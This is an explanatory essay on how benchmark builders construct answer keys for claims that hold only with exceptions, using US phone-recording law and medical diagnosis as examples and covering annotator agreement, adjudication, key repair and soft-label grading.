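# Building evaluation ground truth for claims that hold only with exceptions

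## Claims with exceptions and the answer keys that grade them

A benchmark is a set of test questions used to measure what an AI system can do. Each question and the material used to grade the response form a benchmark item. Graders mark the response against a stored reference called the answer key, also known as ground truth or the gold label. In most benchmarks, the key to an item is a single option or a short phrase. This works well for a fact such as the atomic number of carbon, but less well for a claim with exceptions, which is true in some jurisdictions, periods or cases and false in others. Such claims are common in law, medicine and computer security.

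Take the sentence "You may record a phone call you take part in", and suppose that a benchmark asks whether it is true.

### One sentence under three laws

United States federal law nearly always allows a private person to record a call if that person is a party to it or if one party has consented beforehand. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) makes an exception when the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue).

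New York law has much the same effect, but through its definition of wiretapping. The New York Penal Law's *Eavesdropping; definitions of terms* (2014) limits the term to recording by someone other than the sender or receiver, without the consent of either, so it doesn't cover callers who record their own calls. FindLaw's version, listed as current to January 1, 2026, has the same wording.

The sentence is false as a general rule in California. The California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) makes it a crime to record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment, or both. On a mobile or cordless phone, everyone must consent even if the call is not confidential, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The federal permission is no defence, because Congress left the states free to pass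 stricter laws, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006).

But California's rule has an exception. Under § 633.5 of the Penal Code, one party may record a call without the other's consent to gather evidence that the other is committing extortion, kidnapping, bribery, a violent felony or domestic violence. The governor signed an amendment to the state's privacy act on September 30, 2026, which changes neither the rule nor this exception. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) explains that the amendment stops private lawsuits over websites and apps that log the addressing data of communications, but that people can still sue over confidential calls recorded without everyone's consent.

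An answer key that marks the claim "true" is right for a New Yorker but could get a Californian who relies on it jailed. Marking it "false" is wrong in New York, and also in California if the caller is talking to their blackmailer.

### Five reasons why a claim may hold only sometimes

Several kinds of exception are at work in the phone example, and they call for different repairs to the key.

The rule may vary by place or date, in which case the answer is fixed only once both are specified. California allowed recording a conversation with one party's consent until 1967, when the legislature replaced that law, as Justice Kennard (2002) recounts in *Flanagan v. Flanagan*. In medicine, whether a patient needs a prescription for a given drug depends on the country. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of exam questions in 91 languages, calls such items "region-conditional"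 and includes speed limits, voting ages and prescription policies among them.

A general rule may have written exceptions that apply to one person and not to another in the same place on the same day. Section 633.5 is a legal example. In medicine, doctors treat strep throat with penicillin, except in patients who are allergic to it. Logicians call such a rule defeasible, meaning that its conclusion holds by default and people withdraw it when they learn that an exception applies.

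Vagueness is harder to write down. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words must have "a core of settled meaning" or people could not communicate with them. Around the core is "a penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Somebody has to decide those cases, and the decision doesn't follow from logic or the facts.

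Hart also warned against deciding borderline cases by picking out some features of an ordinary car (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) and treating them as the definition of a vehicle. That test counts an electric toy car as a vehicle but excludes a bicycle, regardless of the rule's purpose. Replacing a vague term in an answer key with a checklist risks the same mistake. California's word "confidential" also has a core and a penumbra. It covers a quiet call to one's doctor, and the statute explicitly excludes a speech at a public gathering, but a call on speakerphone in a half-empty café could be decided either way.

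Some claims describe a tendency, such as "birds fly". Linguists call these sentences generics. They make a general statement without a word like "all" or "most", and can be true despite exceptions such as penguins. Whether a generic is true does not depend only on whether most cases fit it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that "Canadians are right-handed" is false, though most Canadians are, and that "ducks lay eggs" is true, though only some ducks do. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is a medical example of a true generic that most cases do not fit. Because a generic does not list its exceptions, the writer of an answer key cannot copy them from the claim, and counting the cases that fit will not determine the label.

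The last reason has to do with the question more than the rule: it may leave out the deciding facts. "This server needs the patch" is true or false depending on which version of the software the server runs, and once someone names the version nothing conditional remains. *Kearney* was a case of this kind. Brokers in Atlanta had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them, and Georgia requires only one party's consent. The California Supreme Court held that California's law should govern those calls. "May a broker in Atlanta record a client?" therefore has no answer until one knows where the client is. (The court still refused damages for past calls, on the ground that before its ruling a firm could reasonably have been unsure which state's law applied. Even here the date mattered.)

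Benchmark builders can delete a deciding fact without noticing. Romanou and colleagues tested models on each item in its original language and in English translation. In English, Claude Opus 4.7 scored one percentage point lower on questions whose answer is the same everywhere, and 8.2 points lower (67.7 percent, down from 75.9) on questions whose answer depends on the region. The larger drop may be because the original language hints at the country, but that is probably not the whole explanation, since the model also lost 6.2 points on questions about local culture and history, whose answers do not vary by region.

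### Unknown answers and divided experts

A claim with exceptions is different from a question whose answer nobody knows, such as how many people copied a leaked password file before its owner took it down. That question has one answer, which doesn't depend on any conditions, and the right response is "I don't know". By contrast, a lawyer who gets the phone question knows the answer but needs a paragraph to give it.

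A claim with exceptions is also different from a question that experts disagree about. Every lawyer in California could agree about § 633.5, and the rule would still have its exception. Experts can also disagree when the place, date and facts are fixed and no exceptions remain.

California's courts used two tests for whether a conversation was a "confidential communication". One line of cases asked whether a party could reasonably expect that nobody was listening in or recording. Another, starting in 1990, asked whether a party could reasonably expect that nobody would later pass on the content. In *Flanagan*, a stepmother had taped 27 calls between a father and his son. The jury found 24 of them confidential, but the Court of Appeal, using the second test, found only two. A federal appeals court had predicted in 1997 that the California Supreme Court would adopt the second test, but in 2002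 the state court unanimously adopted the first, in an opinion by Kennard. An expert who relied on the federal decision when writing an answer key in 1998 would have had good authority for an answer that turned out wrong.

The ruling ended the disagreement about the test. The vagueness survived it, since people can still argue over what a caller may reasonably expect.

Something similar happened with mobile phone calls. California Penal Code *§ 632.7* (2026) forbids recording them without the consent of all parties, and the Court of Appeal read it as binding only outsiders who intercept a call. In *Smith v. LoanMe, Inc*, Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye held that it also binds the people on the call. According to Courthouse News, she conceded that the wording "conceivably could support" the lower court's reading. Neither side had misread the statute or overlooked an exception, so it would be odd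 to treat every disagreement between experts as one expert's mistake.

### How benchmark builders make a key

Some test questions come with an answer key. Romanou and colleagues took their four-option items from school and university exams, professional certifications and licence tests such as driving tests, where an examining body has already decided what counts as correct.

Where no exam exists, benchmark builders have annotators, who in these fields are usually experts, label each item. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) is a small, well-documented example of the usual procedure. Each item pairs a passage from a French court decision with an article of the Civil Code, and annotators decide whether the passage applies the article without naming it. Two legally trained annotators independently labelled all 1,015 pairs and disagreed on 339. A third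 then adjudicated, choosing one final label for each disputed pair, and chose "no" for 92.6 percent of them. The finished key has 450 "yes" labels and 565 "no" labels. If a benchmark keeps only these final labels, its users can't tell which items the first two annotators disagreed on.

Builders normally report how often their annotators agreed, as evidence that the key is reliable. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

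κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators gave the same label. The other term, pₑ, is the share on which they would match by luck, if each kept to their own overall rate of "yes" and "no" but paid no attention to the items. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than luck. The labels that Floro and colleagues collected came out like this:

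| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 425 | 83 | 508 |
| First annotator: no | 256 | 251 | 507 |
| Total | 681 | 334 | 1,015 |

The annotators agreed on 425 + 251 = 676 items, so pₒ = 676/1,015 = 0.666. The first said "yes" to 50.0 percent of the items and the second to 67.1 percent. By chance, they would both say "yes" to 0.500 × 0.671 of the items and both say "no" to 0.500 × 0.329, which adds up to pₑ = 0.500. Kappa is then (0.666 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.33, which means their agreement was only a third of the way from chance to perfect.

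Kappa can mislead in the other direction too, by being low when annotators almost always agree. As a check, the same two lawyers labelled 100 more pairs that a model had already rejected. The first answered "no" to all 100 and the second to 98. They agreed 98 percent of the time, but at those rates they would also be expected to agree 98 percent of the time by chance, so kappa is exactly zero.

Claims with exceptions create a worse problem, which correcting for chance agreement cannot solve. Suppose two New York lawyers label twenty statements about telephone law, and both mark the same ten true and the other ten false. Kappa is 1. Both marked "You may record a phone call you take part in" as true because it is true in their practice, and neither thought of Los Angeles, where the law differs. Kappa compares the annotators' labels only with each other, not with the law, so a shared oversimplification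 (stating a claim with exceptions as though it had none) does not lower the score. Adjudication does not catch it either. In the French study, the third annotator labelled only the pairs on which the first two had disagreed, so any error the first two shared would enter the key unreviewed.

A typical American lawyer would probably make the same error and write "true," because most American states let one party to a conversation record it without the others' consent, as the lower court observed in *Kearney*.

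### Five views on what the key should hold

Researchers and benchmark builders have proposed five different things for the key to hold.

- It should hold one settled answer, and where experts cannot agree on one, the builder should adjudicate, rewrite the question or drop it.
- It should hold the spread of expert judgments, either as the share of experts behind each option or as the set of options that they consider defensible.
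- It should hold a degree of truth between "true" and "false", or else a list of weighted criteria that a response meets or fails one by one, such as mentioning that some states require everyone's consent.
- It should hold a conditional answer, which for the phone call would begin "yes, if the law that governs the call requires only one party's consent" and go on to the exceptions.
- It should hold a separate answer for each jurisdiction and date, so that New York in January 2026 and California in January 2026 have an entry each.

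## One settled answer for each question

OpenAI built SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, and required every question to have "a single, indisputable answer" (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask which city the couple met in. The answer also had to stay the same over time. Writers could tie a question about a television character to one season of the show, but they could not add "as of 2023", which Wei and colleagues thought contrived.

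Under these rules, SimpleQA would have excluded the sentence about recording phone calls, because its answer differs between states and legislatures can change it.

### Why one answer

The most obvious reason to require a single answer is that grading takes less work. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says that each question must have one answer "for easy grading". A language model compares each response with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses themselves and disagreed with the model's grade on two. A lawyer judging whether a paragraph on California privacy law stated every condition correctly would need much longer, and a second lawyer might give a different mark.

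A single key also makes scores comparable, because everyone who runs the test marks against the same answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up SimpleQA and cut it to 1,000 questions, and *Thomson* (2026), a model report from August, still uses that version. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) likewise requires one distinct, correct answer per question, and it avoids yes-or-no questions because a model can guess the answer.

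Another argument for settled answers is that practical decisions require them. In *Flanagan*, the jury had to decide whether each of 27 recorded conversations was confidential, and it could not answer that lawyers disagree. A doctor treating a patient with strep has to decide whether to prescribe penicillin. If people will use an AI system to help make such decisions, an answer key that only records the disagreement omits the decision itself. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) recounts a stronger claim by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that even hard cases have, in principle, a right answer that proper interpretation can discover. On that view, some members of a divided expert panel are wrong.

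Finally, a question may lack a settled answer because the question itself is bad. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of their finished questions to a third person, whose answers failed to match the key on 56. The automatic grader's mistakes caused 15 of these mismatches, the third person's mistakes caused 13, and faults in the test caused the other 28. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. On others, reputable sources contradicted each other. Still others had more than one correct answer. An exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015, so a model that answers "2015" is marked wrong if the key lists only "2014".

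Haas and colleagues removed 101 of 1,218 questions (8.3 percent) because they were ambiguous or had sources that pointed to different answers, compared with the roughly 3 percent that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The gap may arise because Haas and colleagues, in choosing the 1,218, had favoured questions that several leading models got wrong, and a faulty answer key can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. For numerical answers, they accepted a range. The key for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 gives 8,282 but accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

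### Turning several labels into one

Legal questions seldom come with an answer on which every expert agrees, so the builder needs a procedure for reaching one.

In a majority vote, each expert labels the item alone and the most common label becomes the answer. *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2024) used majority-voted labels from practising lawyers, who marked the parts of laypeople's descriptions of their problems that indicated a particular area of law. Voting is quick and needs no extra expert, but every vote counts the same, so two careless lawyers can outvote a careful one.

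Floro and colleagues used an arbiter, who decides only the items on which two experts disagree. Arbiters are usually more senior than the two experts, and rules vary on whether they may choose a label that neither expert proposed.

In discussion with revision, experts label alone, learn where they disagree, and then reconsider their labels, either in a meeting or separately. A meeting lets them exchange reasons, but the most confident person may sway the others. An arbiter can settle any remaining disagreements.

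*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposed a statistical alternative for cases such as medical records, where clinicians give different answers about the same patient and nobody has the true one. The algorithm estimates the true labels and each expert's error rates together. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote. Treating these as correct, it calculates how often each expert gives each label to true items and to false ones. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

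Suppose three lawyers label ten statements about telephone law:

| Statements | Lawyer A | Lawyer B | Lawyer C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | true | true | true | true |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |
| 5–7 | false | true | false | false |
| 8–10 | false | false | true | false |

The majority calls four statements true and six false. By that standard, A said "false" to one of the four true statements (a rate of 1/4) and to all six false ones (a rate of 1). B and C each said "true" to all four true statements and to three of the six false ones (a rate of 1/2).

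Now take statement 4, where A said "false" and the others said "true". For each possible answer, multiply the share of statements that have it by the rates at which the three lawyers give the labels they gave:

- If the statement is true: 0.4 × 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 0.10
- If the statement is false: 0.6 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.15

The probability that it is false is 0.15 / (0.10 + 0.15) = 0.6. After one round, the algorithm has overturned a two-to-one vote and left the other nine answers unchanged. B and C say "true" so readily that a "true" from them carries little information. They might be lawyers who accept any rule that holds in their own practice, while A remembers the exceptions.

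A second round raises the probability to 0.83, and further rounds push it towards 1. That is high confidence for an estimate based on only ten statements, with no check against the statutes. The calculation also assumes that the lawyers err independently given the true answer. If B and C learned the same wrong rule from the same textbook, the algorithm counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence. Like kappa, it cannot detect an oversimplification that all three share.

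### How legal datasets reach their labels

Builders of legal datasets have mostly used the simpler procedures. In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) reviewed how they handle disagreement and found that they had removed all traces of it from every dataset reviewed. The accompanying publications often gave little information about how the first labels became the final ones.

*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy, 2024) reports that Braun examined 29 publications, with average agreement of 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, 0.675 on Fleiss' kappa and 0.677 on Krippendorff's alpha. The last two measures are similar to Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two annotators. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, 0.80 is reliable and 0.67 is enough for tentative conclusions, so the average alpha only just passes the lower threshold.

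Van Dijck and colleagues then measured what each step of a careful procedure does. Eight law students marked features such as definitions, duties and exceptions in 200 provisions of EU law, after more than ten rounds of training. Two or three students worked on each feature. They then learned which of their labels conflicted with someone else's, though not what the other person had put, and could change their minds. Lastly an arbiter, one of the three researchers, corrected labels that seemed to misapply the guidelines. Krippendorff's alpha for some of the features moved like this:

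| Feature | First labels | After the students' revision | After the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of an exception | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Prohibition | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Power | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Revision helped a good deal with exceptions and prohibitions, which suggests that many of the first disagreements were slips. It helped little with powers and not at all with rights. The students couldn't agree, for example, on whether "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework" imposes a duty or grants a power, and a second look didn't help much.

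Some conflicts over exceptions arose simply because the students saw one provision at a time. One provision let traders go on selling existing stocks that they had produced and labelled before November 12, 2013. That reads like an exception to a general ban, but the students couldn't check whether the ban existed. Reading the rest of the regulation might have settled the question, but more voting would not have.

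The students also labelled 20 of the provisions twice, apparently without noticing. One student's two sets of labels for if-then rules agreed slightly less than chance would predict (a kappa of −0.08), though the first set had matched those of two other annotators well (0.71 and 0.79). Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that the annotators often saw more than one defensible answer. That is plausible, but 20 provisions is a small sample, and a student who hurried through the second round would produce the same pattern.

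Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, used both discussion and an arbiter to settle the labels for 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. Law students marked the types of argument in each decision and judged whether the decision as a whole was formalistic. If a party appeals a day late because their lawyer was in hospital, for example, a formalistic judge dismisses the appeal, since the statute contains no exception. Kappa was 0.65 for the overall judgment. Agreement on argument types ranged from about 0.95 for citing case law to 0.2 for appeals to practical consequences. Better definitions, more examples, flowcharts and repeated revision only modestly improved agreement on the worst types, and Koref and colleagues blame the legal concepts more than the instructions.

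Koref and colleagues required their arbiter to pick a label that an annotator had proposed, so at least two people supported every final label. This rule doesn't constrain the arbiter when two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no label, because they have already proposed both options. It is more useful that the team published every annotator's labels along with the final ones. Anyone who distrusts the arbiter can take a vote instead, run Dawid and Skene's algorithm, or leave out the contested items.

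Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023), in *Annotators-in-the-loop*, moved the discussion earlier. Nine Italian lawyers met three times to negotiate the guidelines for dividing 50 court judgments into sections, and two or three of them then divided each judgment. Agreement was still only moderate, at 0.635 for the main sections and 0.483 for the subsections, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than random marking. In a questionnaire, the lawyers reported being slightly more certain after the meetings, but that doesn't show which labels they doubted. Zanoli and colleagues refused to appoint an arbiter because differences between annotators may reflect real ambiguity in the text.

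Grading against a single answer key takes little effort, but making one for legal questions takes many hours. In the EU study, each student trained for four to eight hours a week over three months, then spent another 30 to 50 hours on the labels. The Czech project took more than 1,000 hours.

### Repairing a key after release

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines. After outside reviewers complained of errors in it, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole set.

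In the first stage, outside experts judged each item's question, answer and worked solution separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts weighed the models' results together with the first group's notes. Only 668 items passed unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to each item that looked fixable, models suggested others, and a final expert chose the smallest edit that kept what the question was meant to test. This process repaired 1,143 items. Zhai and colleagues published the remaining 689 as uncertain, with notes on why and on what kind of specialist might settle them.

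Barely a quarter of the benchmark's items were kept unchanged. This overstates the effect on grading, because some of the repaired items had faults only in the worked solution, which graders don't use.

Zhai and colleagues sort the faults into 19 classes, several of which would be expected when a claim with exceptions is graded against a single key. A question may omit an assumption needed for a unique answer, or its wording may allow several readings. An answer may lack required cases or qualifiers. Legitimate methods may lead to different conclusions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the same benchmark. One physics question about metal fatigue needs a value for the maximum number of loading cycles. The key uses ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

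In all five subjects that Zhai and colleagues repaired, however, the most common fault in the answers was that they were wrong (97.2 percent of answer faults in biology and medicine, and 89.4 percent in mathematics). Missing conditions were not the most common fault in any subject's questions. Yeadon and colleagues looked closely at 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Most of the benchmark's bad reference answers therefore needed better checking, and they give no reason to abandon single answers.

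The repairs raised the scores of the seven models in the main comparison by 8 to 12 percentage points. On the items whose question or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14 to 52 percent. Some of this rise may be circular, because models helped flag the items and draft the repairs, which could have shifted the answer key towards the answers that models tend to give. The repairs broke a tie but otherwise left the ranking of the models unchanged. A bad key can apparently rank models correctly even when the scores it produces are very inaccurate.

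Zhai and colleagues attempted the repair only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought independent experts could reliably check an answer. That restriction matters for law. Among the items that failed the first check in engineering and in the humanities and social sciences, reviewers confirmed fewer than 30 percent of the answers as correct and marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters as uncertain.

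### An arbiter is one more opinion

Critics of the single key can point to the EU study's last column, where agreement on prohibitions rose to 0.98 after arbitration. The arbiter was supposed to remove mistakes and leave honest disagreement standing, but Van Dijck and colleagues doubt that the students had made so many plain mistakes. They think the arbiter probably applied a personal reading of the guidelines and overrode reasonable labels along with careless ones, in which case the high agreement would reflect one person's judgment.

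An arbiter's choice binds nobody outside the dataset, which weakens the defense that law also works this way. When California's courts had two tests for a confidential conversation, Kennard's opinion in *Flanagan* settled the matter because the court had the authority to bind other courts, and lawyers who preferred the other test had to accept it.

The better defence of letting a senior expert settle disagreements is that somebody has to choose, and an expert who reads both labels and the guidelines will probably choose better than chance. That seems right when the disagreement comes from carelessness or missing knowledge. Whether it holds for other disagreements depends on why the experts disagree.

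### Case outcomes as ready-made keys

Builders can avoid arbiters by taking the answer key from court records, since a judge has already decided each case. Steging and Zbiegień object that the recorded outcome may depend on steps that had little to do with the merits. If a company that recorded calls with its clients pays them to drop their lawsuit, no court rules on whether the calls were confidential, and nobody can find out how it would have ruled. If a losing party accepts a judgment, nobody learns whether an appeal would have reversed it. Steging and Zbiegień call this label indeterminacy. Leaving such cases out makes the sample unrepresentative, because parties don't settle or appeal at random.

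Steging and Zbiegień tested how much the choice of labels matters, using rulings on the right to a fair trial from the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases there, and a few go on to a Grand Chamber of 17, whose rulings are final. They treated the Grand Chamber's decisions as the truth, which gave them 191 cases with a true label and left 5,902 Chamber cases without one. They labelled the Chamber cases in nine ways and trained models on each version. The methods included keeping the Chamber's ruling, averaging the seven votes, keeping only unanimous cases and dropping Chamber cases altogether. For one ordinary case, the average predicted chance of a violation ranged from 0.02 to 0.93, depending on the method.

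These models performed poorly, which weakens the result. On the 34 Grand Chamber cases held back for testing, the correlation between predictions and rulings ranged from about −0.06 to 0.23, where 0 is no better than chance, so some of the swing may be noise. The conceptual point doesn't depend on the experiment, because each of the nine methods rests on an assumption that nobody can verify. The usual assumption is that the Chamber decided as the Grand Chamber would have.

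Dworkin's thesis that every legal dispute has a right answer doesn't help here because, even if it is true, a settled lawsuit leaves no record of that answer. Steging and Zbiegień distinguish whether the law fixes an answer from what a court would have done.

A builder who wants to keep a single answer key can change the question. "Was there a violation?" may not have one answer, but "Did the Chamber find a violation?" does, and no later appeal can change it. However, the reworded question tests whether a model can recall or predict what a particular court did, which is different from telling a user whether they may record a phone call.

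## Keeping every answer that experts defend

When the two annotators in the French study disagreed, a third chose the final label, and the answer key left out the other. Many researchers who study annotation would have kept both.

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty made an early case for keeping multiple answers. Their seven "myths" of human annotation include the idea that every item has one correct interpretation. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) call the case for multiple answers perspectivism, and argue that builders should preserve divergent opinions when they make an answer key. According to a survey by Uma and colleagues (2021), annotators disagree irreconcilably on nearly every task in language processing and computer vision.

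In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed "human label variation" as a common name for differences between annotators who are all doing their best. These differences can arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people really disagree, or several answers are correct. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the answers can't all be correct. The term excludes slips of attention, which count as errors.

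Plank accepts that one label is enough for "Does this image contain a bird?" but not for "Is this comment toxic?" An influential study of whether one sentence follows from another found plausible variation in the labels for at least a fifth of the data. A majority vote makes the answer to each such item look like a fact, and the individual labels can't be recovered from the result. Plank therefore asks builders to publish every annotator's labels, from which anyone can still compute the majority, along with information about the annotators and how they worked.

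Koref and colleagues did publish theirs, but a benchmark also needs a way to grade against several labels. Plank points out that most papers proposing new ways to learn from conflicting labels still test their systems against a single label.

### Soft labels

The most direct method is to store the share of experts who chose each option. Researchers call this set of shares a soft label. Suppose ten doctors consider a patient with a sore throat who may have strep, then learn that the patient also has a cough. Six say the cough makes strep less likely, three say it leaves the likelihood unchanged and one says it makes strep more likely, so the soft label is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model predicts the three shares, and the grader measures how far its predictions are from the doctors' shares.

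Three measures are common. Write pₖ for the panel's share for option k and qₖ for the model's:

- Cross-entropy = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ
- Manhattan distance = Σ |pₖ − qₖ|
- Wasserstein distance = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, where Pₖ and Qₖ are the running totals of the shares up to option k

This version of the Wasserstein distance applies to options that come in order and lie one step apart. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each share moved times the number of steps it moves. On all three measures, lower is better. Here is how four predictions would score:

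| Prediction | Less likely | Unchanged | More likely | Cross-entropy | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Models A and B both put 0.2 too little on "less likely". A puts the missing 0.2 on the neighbouring option, and B puts it at the far end of the scale. Manhattan distance scores the two mistakes equally, while Wasserstein distance scores B's as twice as bad. Wasserstein distance therefore makes sense for ordered options like these, but not for options without an order, such as areas of law.

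Under cross-entropy, an exact match scores 0.90 instead of 0. This minimum changes with the panel, so a high score may only mean that the doctors were divided. Model C's score is infinite because it assigned zero probability to answers that some doctors chose.

Switching from a single key to a soft label can also reverse a ranking. Model C is right under the majority label and Model A is wrong, because A's top answer is "unchanged", but A beats C on all three measures in the table.

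The main test of these ideas is LeWiDi, short for "learning with disagreements", a series of competitions in which teams build systems to predict how annotators will disagree. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe the third edition in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. They replaced cross-entropy, citing earlier work on its counterintuitive properties, with Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale and Manhattan distance for the rest. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. One simple baseline gave every item the most frequent distribution in the training data, and another guessed at random.

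| Task | Measure | Best team | Most frequent distribution | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic is a reply (1 to 6)? | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Is a reply ironic? | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Do two questions mean the same (−5 to 5)? | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Does one statement follow from another? | Manhattan, adapted | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |

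The rows aren't comparable with each other, because the worst possible Wasserstein distance depends on the length of the scale. Within each row, the best team beat both baselines. Its distance was about 70 percent below the better baseline's for matching questions, but only about 19 percent below it for irony.

One likely reason is that the same four people labelled every pair of questions, while 506 people each labelled only some of the irony items. The three best teams overall first predicted what each annotator would say and then added up the predictions. Systems built on large language models improved a lot when given examples of an annotator's earlier labels, but little when given demographic facts such as age and gender.

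Every annotator in LeWiDi's test data had also appeared in its training data. The competition therefore showed that systems can learn the habits of people whose labels they have seen. A legal benchmark would need systems to predict how unfamiliar lawyers divide on a new question, which LeWiDi didn't test. None of its four datasets came from law, medicine or security.

### Partial credit from medical exams

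Soft labels require a model to produce probabilities, but most people who ask a chatbot about the law want a sentence. The script concordance test, which medical schools have long used, lets the test-taker give one answer. The student reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then gets a new piece of information and rates how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from "much less likely" (−2) to "much more likely" (+2). A panel of doctors has already taken the same test. An answer's score is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. With the ten doctors above, "less likely" scores 6/6 = 1 point, "unchanged" scores 3/6 = 0.5 and "more likely" scores 1/6 = 0.17.

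In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), McCoy and colleagues turned this into an AI benchmark called SCT-Bench. It has 750 questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared AI models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who have finished that training. In the first version, from February 2025, GPT-4o led four models with 63.6 percent. The models matched or beat the students on several exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. They also did much worse than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams.

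The journal version later that year covered ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives the scores of five:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Of these five, only GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem before answering, yet it beat three of the four reasoning models. Reasoning models overused the extreme answers, and models in general often failed to identify new information that should change nothing. But the top scorer, o3, is a reasoning model, so the training can't be a handicap in every case. All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

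*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025, since updated) tests somewhat newer models. It includes 194 cases that physicians wrote from real emergency-room notes. Evidence arrives step by step, and the model must revise its ranking of the possible diagnoses. Letting GPT-5.2 reason first made no significant difference. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason first made it slightly worse, lowering the correlation between its rankings and the physicians' from 0.636 to 0.591. Mehandru and colleagues contrast these results with a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, in which reasoning models did significantly better on clinical cases with fixed answer keys.

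The cause is more likely to be the task of revising a judgment than a tendency of fixed keys to favor reasoning models, because ER-Reason also has a fixed key. Two emergency physicians scored each step, and a third settled their disagreements. ER-Reason used three physicians because a traditional script concordance test needs a large panel, which is expensive. The first two gave exactly the same score only 52.6 percent of the time, so the key leaves out much of the variation in their judgments. The grading partly compensates by penalizing a one-point miss a quarter as much as a four-point miss.

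Partial credit also changes what it means for an AI system to beat the experts. Suppose an eleventh doctor, from the same population as the ten in the example, has chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of choosing each answer. That doctor can expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.77 points under partial credit and 0.6 under a single key. A model that only ever gives the most popular answer gets 1 in both cases, so it appears to beat a typical doctor by 23 percentage points with partial credit and by 40 with a single key.

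Agreement between experts is a fairer standard for models than a perfect score. The models in ER-Reason still fell short of it. The best model's final rankings correlated at 0.634 with the consensus, while the two physicians' rankings correlated at 0.766 with each other.

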